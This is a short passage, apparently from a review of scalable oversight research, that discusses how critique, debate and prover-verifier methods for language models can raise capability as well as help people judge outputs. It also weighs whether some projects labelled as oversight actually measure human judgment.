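A model that finds its own mistakes can fix them, so work on oversight may also speed up the development of more powerful systems. Saunders and colleagues, for example, found that large models could use their critiques to improve their own summaries, and Kenton and colleagues' debate training produced a better maths solver as well as a more reliable judge. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that attackers can also use bug-finding to find weaknesses in software, but they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to make a real difference to security.

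They respond to the broader concern by arguing that language models will keep improving while human intelligence will not. If people can't tell good outputs from bad ones, training will reward the wrong behaviour in increasingly capable systems. Irving and colleagues add that developers are more likely to use a safe method if it can compete with unsafe ones, which is a practical reason to accept some gain in capability.

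This is a good reason to build tools that improve human judgment, but it doesn't justify every project described as oversight. Xi and colleagues, for instance, present their critic as a step towards scalable oversight but measure its success by how often another model's revised answers are right. That is evidence of greater capability, though it doesn't show whether people could judge those answers any better. Kirchner and colleagues measured both capability and how well people could judge the answers, and their helpful prover improved on both.
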